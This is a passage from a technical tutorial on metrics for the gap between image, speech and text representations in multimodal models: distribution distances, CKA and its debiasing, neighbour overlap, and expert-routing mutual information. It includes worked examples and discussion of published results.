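A linear classifier fails when the modalities differ in spread instead of position. Suppose the image vectors lie evenly on a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, and the text vectors lie evenly on a sphere of radius 2 with the same centre. Both means are zero, so D is zero. The best flat boundary touches the inner sphere and classifies all the images correctly but only a quarter of the texts, for an accuracy of 62.5%. A logistic regression would probably do worse, because no direction is better than any other. A nonlinear classifier that uses vector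 length classifies every vector correctly. CLIP's embeddings all have the same length, so they cannot form two spheres of different radius, but hidden states can if one modality's vectors are longer.

### Comparing whole distributions

Several distances detect differences in spread and shape as well as in position. The energy distance, as Cai and colleagues define it, is

𝓔 = 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

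where x and x′ are independent draws from the images, y and y′ are independent draws from the texts, and E is the average. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Squaring each distance in the formula would reduce it to 2D², which depends only on the means. For the two shells, the average distance is 13/6 between the spheres, 4/3 within the inner one and 8/3 within the outer one, so the energy distance is 1/3 although the centroids coincide.

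The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distances with a similarity function, or kernel, k:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

If k is the dot product, MMD² equals D². The more common choice is k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²), which makes MMD zero only for identical distributions. The bandwidth σ sets the scale of distances to which the kernel is sensitive. Cai and colleagues set it to the median distance between vectors. If σ is far above the typical distance, MMD ranks models much as D² does, and if it is far below, the kernel treats nearly every pair of different vectors as equally dissimilar.

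The Wasserstein distance measures how far the image vectors would have to move for their distribution to match that of the texts. With n vectors in each set, it is the square root of the smallest mean squared distance that can be achieved by pairing each image with a different text. This pairing ignores which caption belongs to which photograph. The squared Wasserstein distance equals D² plus a term for differences in shape, so it is never smaller than D². Its weakness is its sensitivity to sampling noise. In hundreds of dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution contain few vectors that are close to each other, and the distance between the samples falls slowly as n grows, so a split-half baseline is essential.

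Xu and Leiva (2025), in *Multimodal Representation Alignment for Cross-modal Information Retrieval*, recommend the Wasserstein distance as a complement to other measures. They studied three vision-language models, as well as pairs of separately trained vision and language models. The distance is hard to interpret for these pairs, because rotating one model's output would change the distance without changing the information in that output.

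A simpler alternative, the Fréchet distance, uses only the means and the covariance matrices S of the two modalities:

F² = D² + Tr(Sₓ + Sᵧ − 2(SₓSᵧ)^½)

F² equals the squared Wasserstein distance for normal distributions and is a lower bound on it for other distributions. For the two shells, F² is 1, the squared difference of their radii. Estimating the covariance matrices reliably requires many more inputs than the embeddings have dimensions.

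On 2,500 COCO pairs, *Fill the Gap* (Role, Meyer and Amblard, 2025) reports Fréchet distances of 287 for CLIP and 1.39 for SigLIP, a similar model with a different loss. Even the squared distance between sets of unit vectors cannot exceed 4. The CLIP embeddings must therefore have been longer than unit length, so the two numbers do not show that CLIP has the larger gap. Role and colleagues warn that Euclidean comparisons can mislead when embeddings differ in scale.

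Their other measures depend only on rankings. They pool all the images and texts and use each item as a search query. For image queries, they divide the number whose nearest neighbour is an image by the number whose nearest neighbour is a text, and they do the reverse for text queries. The query has to be excluded from the search, or it would always be its own nearest neighbour. With SigLIP, every query's nearest neighbour was from its own modality, so both ratios were infinite. CLIP's ratio was infinite for image queries and 416 for text queries. The two models are therefore almost equally separated on this measure, although their Fréchet distances differ by a factor of 200. Reporting the fraction of same-modality neighbours instead would avoid the infinities and give a chance level of about 50%.

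This measure can't distinguish between models once nearly every nearest neighbour has the same modality as the query, so Role and colleagues also record the rank of the first item from the other modality. For SigLIP's image queries on COCO, the first text appeared on average at rank 2,500, behind all 2,499 other images. For its text queries, the first image appeared on average at rank 1,061, ahead of more than half of the texts. For LLM2CLIP, which uses a large language model as its text encoder, the average ranks were 96 and 133 respectively, so its modalities were less separated than SigLIP's but still far from mixed.

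Cai and colleagues computed several distances for the same nine pretrained models on 5,000 COCO images, with up to five captions per image. The table gives results for five of the models. Centroid cosine is the cosine between x̄ and ȳ, and retrieval is the share of images whose top-ranked text is a correct caption.

| Model | Centroid distance | Centroid cosine | Energy distance | MMD² | Retrieval |
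|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-bigG-14 | 0.598 | 0.384 | 0.288 | 0.129 | 67.0% |
| RN101 | 0.670 | 0.604 | 0.443 | 0.228 | 49.8% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0.697 | 0.048 | 0.375 | 0.159 | 66.2% |
| PE-Core-L-14-336 | 0.854 | 0.097 | 0.599 | 0.255 | 74.1% |
| ViT-L-14 | 0.898 | 0.184 | 0.697 | 0.303 | 56.9% |

Energy distance and MMD rank the nine models in the same order, except that the last two are swapped. Centroid cosine ranks them very differently. ViT-H-14's centroids diverge the most in direction of all nine models, but the distance between them is the third smallest, probably because they are short. Assuming each model's image and text centroids are equally long, their length is about 0.51 in ViT-H-14 and 0.75 in RN101. ViT-H-14 spreads each modality more widely, so its centroids lie nearer the centre of the sphere and nearer each other, even though they point in almost perpendicular directions.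 Centroid cosine alone would therefore be a poor summary of the gap.

### Does a larger gap mean a worse model?

Schrodi and colleagues found no sign that a larger gap between image and text embeddings hurts performance. They compared 98 pretrained models on COCO retrieval and ImageNet classification. Both centroid distance and RMG had either no correlation or a weak positive correlation with performance. They had started with 112 models and dropped those fine-tuned for a specific task, earlier checkpoints of the same model, and models with less than 5% retrieval accuracy.

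They attribute this to confounding. Among models trained on large datasets, model size had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) of 0.58 with retrieval and 0.62 with classification, and both correlations were stronger than those for the gap. If larger models also tend to have larger gaps, a larger gap will seem beneficial even if it has no effect or does some harm.

The paper says that the correlation becomes negative after controlling for such factors, but the evidence is thin. It controls for them by comparing models trained on the same dataset, which can still differ in size. Five datasets had at least seven models each, and two tasks per dataset gave ten correlations. For RMG, seven were negative, but only two of these were significant at the 5% level, and one positive correlation was significant too. If each sign were decided by a coin toss, seven or more would be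 negative 17% of the time. For centroid distance, six were negative. The comparison shows that a large gap does not prevent good performance, but not whether a smaller one would help.

Training similar models with different gaps avoids some of this confounding. Yaras and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on COCO, with three runs per setting, and varied the gap by controlling the temperature or exchanging features between the modalities. Models with smaller gaps performed better at retrieval, but gap size had no clear relation to image classification performance. On a difficult visual question-answering test, accuracy was 14.3% at a gap of 0.294, 11.9% at 0.122 and 14.8% at 0.019. The training changes may have affected retrieval in other ways, so the smaller gap is not necessarily what improved it.

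Results are also mixed among the nine models of Cai and colleagues, where PE-Core-L-14-336 has the best retrieval performance and one of the larger gaps. Xu and Leiva likewise found that the size of the gap does not necessarily predict retrieval performance. A larger gap need not hurt retrieval, because retrieving captions for an image only requires ranking texts against one another, and moving all the texts away from the images can leave their order unchanged.

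### Hidden states inside a decoder

After pooling or sampling tokens, a researcher can compute the same metrics at every layer of a decoder and plot them against depth. However, centroid distance depends on the length of the hidden states, which tends to grow with depth because each block adds its output to the existing state. If every hidden state doubled in length between layers 10 and 20 without changing direction, the centroid distance would also double, and the plot would seem to show the modalities moving apart. If the modalities instead converged in direction while their vectors grew, the centroid distance might stay flat.

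A large component shared by all tokens also complicates the measurement. Adding the same large vector to every image and text token leaves the distances between them unchanged but raises their cosines. The table shows how the metrics respond to these changes and to a change in the length of one modality's vectors.

| Metric | All vectors double in length | Both modalities gain the same large constant | Only one modality's vectors grow longer |
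|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Doubles | No change | Changes |
| Centroid cosine | No change | Rises towards 1 | Little or no change |
| RMG | No change | Little change | No change |
| Linear separability | No change | No change | Can change |
| Energy distance | Doubles | No change | Changes |
| MMD with median bandwidth | No change | No change | Changes |
| Squared Fréchet distance | Quadruples | No change | Changes |

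RMG is stable under a shared constant because the constant shrinks all cosine dissimilarities by about the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The entries for linear separability assume a classifier with no penalty on large weights, because with such a penalty, rescaling the vectors can change the accuracy.

A few very large coordinates can have the same effect as a shared constant. Suppose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and the values for image and text tokens are unrelated, with a typical size of 1. The cosine between an image token and a text token is then near 0. If two of the coordinates are instead 50 in every token, they add 5,000 to both the dot product and each squared length. The other 4,094 coordinates add about 4,094 to each squared length, so the cosine rises to about 5,000/9,094, or 0.55, even though the image and text values in those coordinates are still unrelated.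 Sink tokens have extreme coordinates, so they can inflate the cosine in the same way.

No single normalisation solves all these problems, and each one removes something that might matter:

- Rescaling every hidden state to length one removes growth with depth. It also removes any difference in length between the modalities, such as the two shells above, and it leaves large coordinates dominant.
- Dividing a whole layer by one number, such as the typical length of its vectors, removes growth but keeps differences in length between the modalities.
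- Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation stops a few coordinates from dominating, but gives more weight to coordinates that contain only noise.
- Applying the decoder's own normalisation gives the vectors that the next block receives. In many current models this step divides the hidden state by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can shrink or enlarge the extreme ones.

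The standard deviation used to rescale a coordinate should be computed within each modality. If it is computed over images and texts together, the gap between them increases it, so the rescaled difference between the means can never exceed 2, however cleanly the coordinate separates the modalities.

Subtracting the overall mean is a common way to remove a shared component, but the centroid cosine can't measure the gap afterward. With equal numbers of images and texts, the overall mean lies halfway between the two centroids. Subtracting it makes the centroids point in exactly opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 in every layer, whatever the size of the gap. The variance share η avoids this problem because it doesn't change when a constant is subtracted or the whole layer is rescaled.

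Image and text tokens already differ when they enter a decoder, so a linear classifier may separate them with close to 100% accuracy at every layer. Its accuracy then cannot show whether the modalities are converging. A more informative measure is the distance between the image and text means along the classifier's direction, divided by the standard deviation within each modality and computed on held-out inputs. This can fall from 20 to 6 while the accuracy stays above 99%.

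The Modality Integration Rate, a metric from 2024, divides the image and text token vectors in each layer by the average length of the text vectors, discards outliers, and computes the Fréchet distance between the modalities. It then takes the logarithm of the sum over all layers, so a lower rate means closer distributions. Both modalities share one scaling factor, so differences in length between them still affect the result. The single number is convenient for comparing versions of one model, but two models can have the same rate when one separates the modalities in its early layers and the other in its late ones. The sum also has more terms in models with more layers. The separate layer values are more useful for finding where in the network the modalities converge.

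## Comparing how the two modalities arrange the same examples

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and related metrics compare how the modalities arrange the same paired examples. Unlike distances, they don't depend on where each modality lies, so they don't require a shared space.

### Linear CKA step by step

As before, row i of X is the vector for photograph i, and row i of Y is the vector for its caption.

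1. Centre each matrix by subtracting the mean photograph from every row of X and the mean caption from every row of Y.
2. Compute two n-by-n similarity matrices from the centred vectors, K = XXᵀ for the photographs and L = YYᵀ for the captions. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of photographs i and j, and it is large and positive when both differ from the average photograph in the same direction.
3. Treat each matrix as a list of n² numbers and take the cosine between the two lists:

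CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 only if K is a multiple of L. "Linear" refers to the dot product in the second step. Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another similarity function, such as the Gaussian kernel used in the maximum mean discrepancy.

Suppose four photographs lie at (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Their mean is zero, so centring changes nothing. K has 1 on the diagonal, −1 for the two opposite pairs (photographs 1 and 2, and 3 and 4) and 0 elsewhere, so ‖K‖² is 8. If each caption lies at its photograph's position plus (10,0), the centroid distance is 10 and a vertical line separates the modalities perfectly. But centring removes the shift, so L equals K and CKA is 1.

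In the next example, the captions have the original four points in a different order, (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0), (0,−1). The centroid distance is now 0. Captions 1 and 3 are opposite, as are captions 2 and 4, so the −1 entries of L fall where K has zeros. Only the diagonal entries are nonzero in both matrices, so CKA is 4/8, or 0.5.

A CKA of 0.5 is no evidence of correspondence here, because the average over all 24 ways to assign the four points to the captions is 0.67. Eight of these assignments keep the opposite pairs together and give a CKA of 1, and the other sixteen give 0.5.

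### What the score leaves out

Adding the same vector to every vector in either modality doesn't change CKA, because centring removes it. Rotating or reflecting the vectors with an orthogonal matrix Q doesn't change it either, because XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying them all by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator of CKA equally, so the ratio stays the same.

Stretching one axis does change the score. Tripling the photographs' first coordinate lowers their CKA with the unstretched captions from 1 to 0.78. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, gives the same score after any invertible linear map, including such a stretch. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that when the vectors have more dimensions than there are examples, this method treats all full-rank representations as equivalent.

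Because of its invariances, CKA cannot detect a centroid gap or a difference between the subspaces that the modalities occupy. Suppose each photograph in the example lies at (a,b,0,0) in a four-dimensional space and its caption lies at (0,0,a,b). CKA is then 1, although no coordinate varies in both modalities.

Principal angles measure this second kind of separation. The researcher finds the r directions in which the centred photographs vary most, makes them the unit-length columns of a matrix U, and does the same for the captions with a matrix V. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. An angle of 0° means the two subspaces share a direction. If all the angles are 90°, as in the four-dimensional example, the subspaces are orthogonal. Principal angles don't depend on where the centroids are, so they complement centroid distance but can't replace it.

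The result depends on r, the dimension of the subspaces. If r equals the full dimension of the space, every angle is 0°. In a large space, small subspaces are nearly perpendicular by chance, because the average squared cosine between two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space is r/d, or 0.012 for r = 50 and d = 4,096. The split-half baseline gives a reference for the other extreme, closely aligned subspaces.

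### Dissimilarity rankings and nearest neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of different examples within each modality, then takes the rank correlation between the two resulting lists of n(n − 1)/2 numbers. It is closely related to CKA. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, point out that comparing K and L is equivalent to comparing two matrices of squared Euclidean distances after centring their rows and columns. RSA usually differs in that it uses ranks and leaves out the diagonal.

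RSA's invariances depend on the dissimilarity measure. With Euclidean distances, the shifted captions in the four-point example score 1, as they do with CKA, but with cosine dissimilarities they score 0. Cosines depend on the position of the origin, and all four captions lie in nearly the same direction from (0,0). Cosine-based RSA can therefore give a low score simply because one modality lies far from the origin. Centring each modality first prevents this.

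Neighbour overlap, or mutual k-nearest-neighbour agreement, uses even less of the data. For each example, it finds the k photographs nearest to its photograph and the k captions nearest to its caption, then computes the fraction of examples that the two sets share. The score is the average of this fraction over all n examples. Its chance level is k/(n − 1), regardless of the width of the vectors. If neighbours are chosen by cosine similarity, the score also depends on the origin. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy found in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that centring and normalising the vectors consistently increased the measured alignment between models.

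A hybrid measure restricts CKA to near neighbours. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) tested how well such scores predict which encoders will work well together. It computed CKA for 36 pairs of a vision encoder and a text encoder, then trained small networks to project each pair into a common space. In all eight evaluations, CKA restricted to ten neighbours predicted how the pairs would rank on retrieval better than ordinary CKA did. It was less reliable for picking the best pair. When one encoder was left out of the comparison, the top-scoring pair fell up to 6.98 points short of the best, compared with 4.52 points for ordinary CKA.

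### The chance level of CKA

The average over random pairings has an exact formula. Shuffling the captions rearranges the entries of L but leaves ‖L‖ unchanged, so only the numerator of CKA varies. Because of centring, every row of K sums to zero, and its off-diagonal entries therefore sum to −tr K, where the trace tr K is the sum of the diagonal. The same holds for L. After a random shuffle, the expected value of a diagonal entry of L is tr L/n, and that of an off-diagonal entry is −tr L/(n(n − 1)). The expected numerator is then

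tr K · tr L/n + tr K · tr L/(n(n − 1)) = tr K · tr L/(n − 1)

Dividing by the two norms gives

chance CKA = √(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1), where PR(X) = (tr K)² / ‖K‖²

PR, the participation ratio, is an effective dimension. If the vectors vary equally in r directions and not at all in others, PR is r. PR is smaller than the number of directions when a few of them contain most of the variance. In the four-point example the trace is 4, so PR is 16/8 = 2 for both modalities. The chance level is therefore 2/3, which matches the result from counting the pairings.

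The formula helps with planning sample size. If both modalities have an effective dimension of 100, keeping the chance level at 0.05 takes about 2,000 pairs. Under the same formula, the chance level can vary between layers of one decoder, even though all its hidden states have the same width. With 500 pairs, effective dimensions of 10 in a middle layer and 200 in a late layer would give chance levels of 0.02 and 0.40. CKA could therefore rise steeply with depth without any gain in correspondence, so each layer needs its own baseline.

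### Bias in small samples and its correction

For vectors of independent random numbers, the effective dimension is about nd/(n + d), where d is the width. The chance level is then about

√(dₓdᵧ / ((n + dₓ)(n + dᵧ)))

With 1,024 pairs and vectors of 1,024 entries in both modalities, this is 0.5. With 8,192 entries it is 0.89.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) cite a nearly identical approximation and demonstrate the effect in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix to other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns even though the matrices were unrelated. The score should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 according to the formula, and it approaches 1 only if both matrices have far more columns than rows.

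Murphy and colleagues then compared layers of two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, using functional MRI (fMRI) for 720 pictures and magnetoencephalography (MEG) for 1,854. Ordinary CKA increased over the layers, even when they shuffled the recordings so that none was paired with its own picture. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that later layers resemble the brain more. For the MEG data, the true and shuffled pairings gave equal scores.

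The excess comes from the diagonals of K and L. A diagonal entry compares an example with itself, so it is always positive, and multiplying two positive diagonals adds to the score whatever the pairing. The correction starts from similarity matrices computed without centring. It sets their diagonals to zero, giving K° and L°, and replaces Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ with

h(K, L) = [S + ab / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2c / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

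Here S is the sum of K°ᵢⱼL°ᵢⱼ over all entries, a and b are the sums of all entries of K° and L°, and c is the sum over examples of each example's row total in K° times its row total in L°. The terms with a, b and c do the centring. Debiased CKA is h(K, L) divided by √(h(K, K) h(L, L)). It can be negative, and its average over random pairings is exactly zero. In Murphy and colleagues' comparison, it was about zero for random and shuffled data, was slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI data, and showed no alignment for MEG data.

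The table applies all these metrics to the four-point example, with Euclidean distances for RSA and two neighbours for overlap.

| Position of the captions | Centroid distance | CKA | Debiased CKA | RSA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each photograph's point plus (10,0) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same four points, reordered | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over all orders of the four points | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

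The diagonals also inflate the measured CKA when the similarity is real. Gröger and colleagues analyse a simple model in which each pair of vectors shares part of its content, and show that the measured CKA approaches 1 as the number of entries per vector grows, whatever the true value. If the true CKA in this model is 0.25 and there are 1,024 pairs, the expected measurement is about 0.63 for vectors of 1,024 entries and 0.85 for vectors of 4,096.

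Debiasing removes most of this bias, but not all. Software often labels the debiased score "unbiased CKA", but although the individual terms h are unbiased when the set of features is fixed, a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. A debiased score of zero is a reliable reference point for "no correspondence", but a score such as 0.4 may be somewhat off in a small sample.

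Xiong and colleagues study an alternative, the centered kernel distance, which is the distance between the two similarity structures instead of their cosine. Its square does have an unbiased estimator, but they do not recommend it over CKA in general. Because it lacks CKA's normalisation, doubling the length of all image vectors changes the result, so hidden states would need rescaling before the modalities are compared.

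### Dominant directions, outliers and symmetries

CKA gives extra weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. If λᵢ is the variance of the photographs along their i-th principal direction, and μⱼ is the same for the captions, then

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²)

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation, across examples, between the photographs' position along direction i and the captions' position along direction j. Suppose each modality has one direction with a variance of 10 and fifty with a variance of 1. The large direction accounts for 10/60, or 17%, of the total variance, but for 100/150 of the sum of squares. If the modalities agree perfectly along that direction and are unrelated along the other fifty, CKA in a large sample is about 0.67. The large direction might encode something as simple as whether the scene is indoors. Removing the top direction from each modality and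 recomputing CKA shows how much of the score depended on it.

A single outlier can have a similar effect. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated random vectors in 100 dimensions, all of about the same length, CKA is about 0.09. If both vectors of one pair become ten times as long, it rises to about 0.48. A shuffle test does not catch this, because nearly every shuffle breaks up the outlying pair and gives a CKA of about 0.05, which makes the original score look like strong evidence of correspondence. One such pair barely affects debiased CKA, since the outlier acts mainly through the diagonal of the similarity matrices, which debiasing leaves out. But with two outlying pairs that lie close together in both modalities, such as two blank images with empty captions, debiased CKA rises from about 0 to about 0.6. Outliers of this kind can occur in hidden states, most likely because of sink tokens, but not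 in unit-length embeddings.

Murphy and colleagues also cite Davari and colleagues, who showed that moving a subset of the examples can raise or lower CKA without changing what the network does. Two equally useful codes can also have a low CKA. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four neurons that encode an angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred angle and is silent for angles more than 90° away. The preferred angles are 90° apart, and shifting all four by the same amount leaves the code equally good for any task that treats all angles alike.

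The similarity matrix changes nevertheless. If the inputs are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and the neurons prefer exactly these angles, each input activates one neuron, and the dot product between any two different inputs is 0. If the preferred angles shift by 45°, each input activates two neurons, and adjacent inputs have a dot product of 0.5. The CKA between the two codes is 0.82, which is also its chance level, because all four inputs are equally far apart in the first code and every pairing therefore gets the same score. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks trained to encode images. A low CKA therefore does not establish that two representations contain different information or support different behaviour.

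### Neighbour orderings in CLIP and SigLIP

CLIP and similar models place images and text in one space. Schrodi and colleagues tested whether the two modalities are arranged the same way there, apart from the gap, by comparing classes instead of single pictures. For each class in an image-classification dataset, they averaged the embeddings within each modality, ranked all the other classes by closeness, and compared the image ranking with the text ranking. Their measure, the normalised Kendall distance, is the fraction of pairs of classes that the two rankings put in opposite order. It is 0 for identical rankings and averages 0.5 for unrelated ones.

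| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Three 100-class subsets of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

Schrodi and colleagues conclude that the orderings are dissimilar, and that this is one reason why shifting the text embeddings onto the image embeddings closes the gap without improving performance. The numbers support the stronger conclusion that the orderings look unrelated, except for CLIP on CIFAR-10.

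However, the measure gives little weight to near neighbours. With 100 classes, if images and text agreed perfectly on the five nearest classes but ordered the other 94 in each ranking at random, the distance would still be 0.45. Values this close to 0.5 suggest that even the nearest classes matched poorly. Measuring neighbour overlap on the same class averages, and comparing it with the overlap after shuffling the class names, would test this directly. Averaging over each class also removes any agreement about how individual images within it relate to one another.

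### Speech and text, layer by layer

A spoken question and its transcript match in content far more closely than a photograph and its caption, so they allow a cleaner comparison of how a network arranges the two modalities. Hsu, Tian and colleagues gave speech language models the same questions as audio and as text in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026). The models were less accurate with audio. On a set of reasoning tasks, for example, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.7% of the written questions correctly and 59.9% of the spoken ones.

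Hsu and colleagues computed CKA within each question, so the examples are token positions rather than whole inputs. Speech produces more vectors than text, so they matched each text token to a stretch of audio using dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences while preserving their order. They then compared every speech layer with every text layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, similarity was low in the early layers and rose in the middle ones, where a speech layer was about equally similar to several text layers. Alignment was weak in Qwen2-Audio.

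One question has few tokens compared with the width of the hidden states, so ordinary CKA may be high by chance, and raw scores mean little without a baseline. Hsu and colleagues shuffled the text positions to get a baseline and report the difference between the original and shuffled scores. For the two models with clear alignment, CKA in the middle layers exceeded the shuffled baseline by 0.09 to 0.13 on both test sets, with 95% intervals well above zero.

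Shuffling positions may set the baseline too low, partly because it separates neighbouring tokens, as already described for speech and video. The matching algorithm also selects its path by searching for similar hidden states, so a fair baseline would repeat that search after each shuffle. Comparing a spoken question with the transcript of a different question, matched in the same way, would address both problems.

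Despite this alignment, the model did not always answer the same way from text and speech. Hsu and colleagues estimated its margin at each layer, meaning the probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, and averaged it over the last six of Qwen2.5-Omni's 28 layers. For the 233 questions that the model answered correctly from text but not from speech, the margin was 0.135 higher with text. For the 107 that it answered correctly from speech but not from text, the margin was 0.230 higher with speech. Some difference of this kind was expected because they had sorted the questions by outcome. The result shows that the divergence is in the late layers but does not explain why it occurs.

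One possible explanation is that CKA does not change when all of one modality's vectors are shifted or rotated together, whereas the output of the later layers does, because their weights are fixed. Speech and text could have the same arrangement in the middle layers, which would give a high CKA, but occupy different positions or directions. The later layers would then process them differently. Measuring centroid distance and principal angles at the same layers would show whether this is the case.

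### Does cross-modal similarity rise with scale?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that separately trained networks converge on a common representation of the world as they improve, even across modalities. Their main evidence was that stronger language models had more neighbour overlap with vision models. They reported only a very weak trend when they used CKA instead.

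The claim that the trend in CKA reflects model size comes from Gröger and colleagues, who identify two confounds. Wider vectors tend to raise the chance level at a fixed number of examples. Deeper models supply more layer pairs, and researchers usually report the best-scoring pair. Gröger and colleagues replace the raw score s with

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

where τ is the 95th percentile of the scores from shuffled pairs. They recommend at least 200 shuffles. With τ at 0.90, a raw score of 0.92 becomes 0.20. *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) follows similar practice, reporting CKA and neighbour overlap both raw and calibrated against 200 shuffles.

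Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They repeated the search for the best layers in every shuffle. The table gives the correlation between language-model capability and each similarity score.

| Metric | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
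| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both kinds of metric, so the dispute is only about the trend. Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears while local convergence remains. But a correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is still considerable, and the case for no trend at all rests mainly on debiased CKA. They also found no alignment after calibration when they used kernel CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends on exact distances between close neighbours. Examples that are neighbours in one modality are to some extent neighbours in the other, but the distances between them don't match.

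Bangachev and colleagues dispute the explanation for the width effect, because Gröger and colleagues derive it for random vectors and real embeddings are highly structured. They argue instead that a wider model has room for more feature directions that are nearly perpendicular, so features interfere less with one another and the similarity between models really does increase. This is a fair objection to the derivation but less so to the calibration, which shuffles real embeddings and assumes nothing about their structure. Among real vision models of the same family, the threshold τ rose with width (correlation 0.88) at a fixed sample size. Width could both raise the chance level and improve the true match.

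Neighbour overlap is also imperfect evidence, because the nearest image to a query in a sparse collection may be only loosely related to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that ten neighbours among 1,024 examples, roughly the nearest 1%, are not local in any strong sense. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to a million, the average cosine similarity between a query image and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91.

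The two modalities agreed less on an example's nearest neighbours when a larger collection offered closer ones. For a photograph of a car, for instance, a vision model finds cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make. Overlap at k = 10 between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 examples to 0.008 with 15 million, while overlap between models of the same modality stayed stable. Cross-modal overlap was also stable when k grew in proportion to the collection.

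The chance level falls too, and an overlap of 0.008 is still more than ten thousand times what random neighbours would give. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a small overlap far above chance indicates partial agreement rather than convergence. They argue that the agreement Gröger and colleagues still find after calibration is itself coarse agreement about categories. Koepke and colleagues also found that the upward trend levels off for recent language models. Gröger and colleagues tested language models from the older BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families.

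These findings support a narrower claim than the original hypothesis. In collections of about a thousand examples, stronger models in those older families match vision models more closely on which examples are broadly alike. That trend may not be due to scale. *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) compared 24 text models with 14 vision models. Text models trained to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same text aligned better with the vision models than next-word predictors of similar or much larger size did. A comparison across scales therefore has to hold the training objective fixed as well as correct for width and depth.

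## Measuring how expert routing depends on modality

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router's choices show which experts process each token. Measuring how these choices depend on modality mostly means counting how many tokens of each modality go to each expert, without computing distances between representations or placing them in a shared space. But the counts change greatly with the ratio of image to text tokens and the kind of text in the sample, so published figures for the same model can seem to contradict each other.

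### From router logs to probabilities

The measurement has three steps:

1. Run the inputs through the model. In every mixture-of-experts layer, save the k experts that the router picks for each token, along with the token's label (image, text or template).
2. For each input, layer and modality, count how often the router picks each expert. Keeping the counts separate by input allows a bootstrap over inputs later.
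3. In each layer, add up the counts over all inputs and divide by the modality's total. This gives P(e | image) and P(e | text).

The logging is cheap. Ge and colleagues recorded Qwen3-VL's routing for 2,767 test items in 13 minutes on one GPU.

Each layer needs its own pair of distributions, because expert 7 in one layer does not correspond to expert 7 in the next. Averaging the final results over layers is fine, but adding up counts by expert number would mix unrelated components.

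The router picks k different experts for each token, so no expert can receive more than 1/k of a modality's selections. With 8 picks from 128 experts, the entropy of P(E | image) is therefore between 3 and 7 bits. It is 3 bits when every image token goes to the same eight experts.

Counting how often each expert is picked treats a token's first and eighth choices as equal, although the router may give the first a much larger weight. Adding up the weights gₑ accounts for this. The two methods can give different results, so a paper should state which one it uses.

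### How many bits an expert reveals

Routing mutual information is the number of bits that the chosen expert reveals about a token's modality:

I(M; E) = H(E) − P(image) H(E | image) − P(text) H(E | text)

H(E) is the entropy of the overall expert distribution, which is the average of the image and text distributions weighted by P(image) and P(text). The other two entropies are those of the image and text distributions separately. If both weights are ½, the formula equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the image and text distributions.

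The information is at most H(M), the entropy of the modality, which is 1 bit for two equally weighted modalities and log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits) for three.

Suppose a layer has four experts. Image selections divide among them in the proportions 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and text selections have the same proportions in reverse order. Each distribution has an entropy of 1.648 bits. An equal mixture of the two is (0.275, 0.225, 0.225, 0.275), with an entropy of 1.993 bits, so the routing mutual information is 0.345 bits.

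An equivalent formula shows how much each expert contributes. Define an expert's balanced text share as

s = P(e | text) / (P(e | image) + P(e | text))

This is the fraction of its selections that would come from text if both modalities had equal total weight. With equal weights,

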